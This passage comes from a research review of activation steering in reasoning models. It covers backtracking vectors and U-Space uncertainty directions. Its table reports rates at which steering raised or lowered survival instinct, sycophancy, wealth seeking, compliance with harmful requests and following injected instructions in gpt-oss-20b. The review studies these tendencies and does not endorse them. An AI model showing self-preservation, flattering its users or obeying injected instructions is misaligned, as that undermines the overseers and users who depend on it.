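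The original recipe for the distills is vulnerable to this problem because it draws mostly on the backtracking passage itself. The earlier tokens that worked better for Ward and colleagues are closer to prediction. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* provides another hint. Its vector, built only from reliable boundaries and then cleaned in a separate step, raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8% to 78.4%. SEAL's vector reached 73.4% with about the same number of reflection keywords. Responses were capped at 4,096 tokens, so some of the gain over the unsteered model probably came from finishing in time.

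### Why steering failed on some behaviours

Kortukov and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the models. Difference-of-means steering added a vector from the final answers, which by their account represents detection. Their own method left the activations alone. It generated ten candidates for each next sentence, used a prediction probe to score them, and kept the best one. These are the results in gpt-oss-20b:

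| Behaviour | Selecting against it | No steering | Selecting for it | Difference-of-means steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 10.3% | 24.0% | 60.2% | Worked |
| Survival instinct | 34.7% | 51.8% | 63.3% | Worked |
| Sycophancy | 43.2% | 58.5% | 86.7% | Worked |
| Wealth seeking | 6.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% | Broke the output |
| Complying with harmful requests | 3.3% | 15.7% | 43.3% | Broke the output |
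| Following injected instructions | 58.0% | 85.3% | 94.0% | Broke the output |

Kortukov and colleagues mention only two failures of difference-of-means steering in the introduction, but they name these three in the results and the appendix. Where it worked, it changed the behaviour more than their own method did. Selecting sentences also had side effects, since 18% of the responses selected for wealth seeking did not follow the required format.

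Steering gpt-oss might have worked at an earlier layer or with a weaker push, so the failures do not show that it lacks usable directions. Kortukov and colleagues steered it at layer 20 of 24 (83% of its depth), but steered the other three models at about half their depth. Their weakest push, added at every generated token, was half the length of an average activation. In Qwen3, Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction shortened continuations most at half that strength.

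The comparison also does not show whether a prediction vector steers better than a detection vector, because the two methods intervene in different ways. Adding a prediction vector to the activations would separate the effect of the vector from that of the method. The same procedure could produce a prediction vector for backtracking in gpt-oss-20b, by contrasting points where most continuations reconsider earlier reasoning with points where few do. Compute is not a serious obstacle, since Kortukov and colleagues resampled this model on a single graphics card in four to nine hours per dataset.

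Another approach avoids reasoning traces altogether. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, start from words that express doubt or certainty. They estimate how a change at a middle layer affects the final layer on average, written as a matrix J, and use it to carry each word's output vector back:

direction for a word = Jᵀ × the word's output vector

Braun and colleagues built four uncertainty directions by subtracting the average activation for words of certainty from the average for words of doubt. The directions cover ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. In their examples from Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, adding the directions made models hesitate even on simple questions. They did not test gpt-oss or R1. Because the method starts from words of doubt, anyone who tries it on either model would need to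 show that the model reopens its reasoning rather than just sounding less sure.
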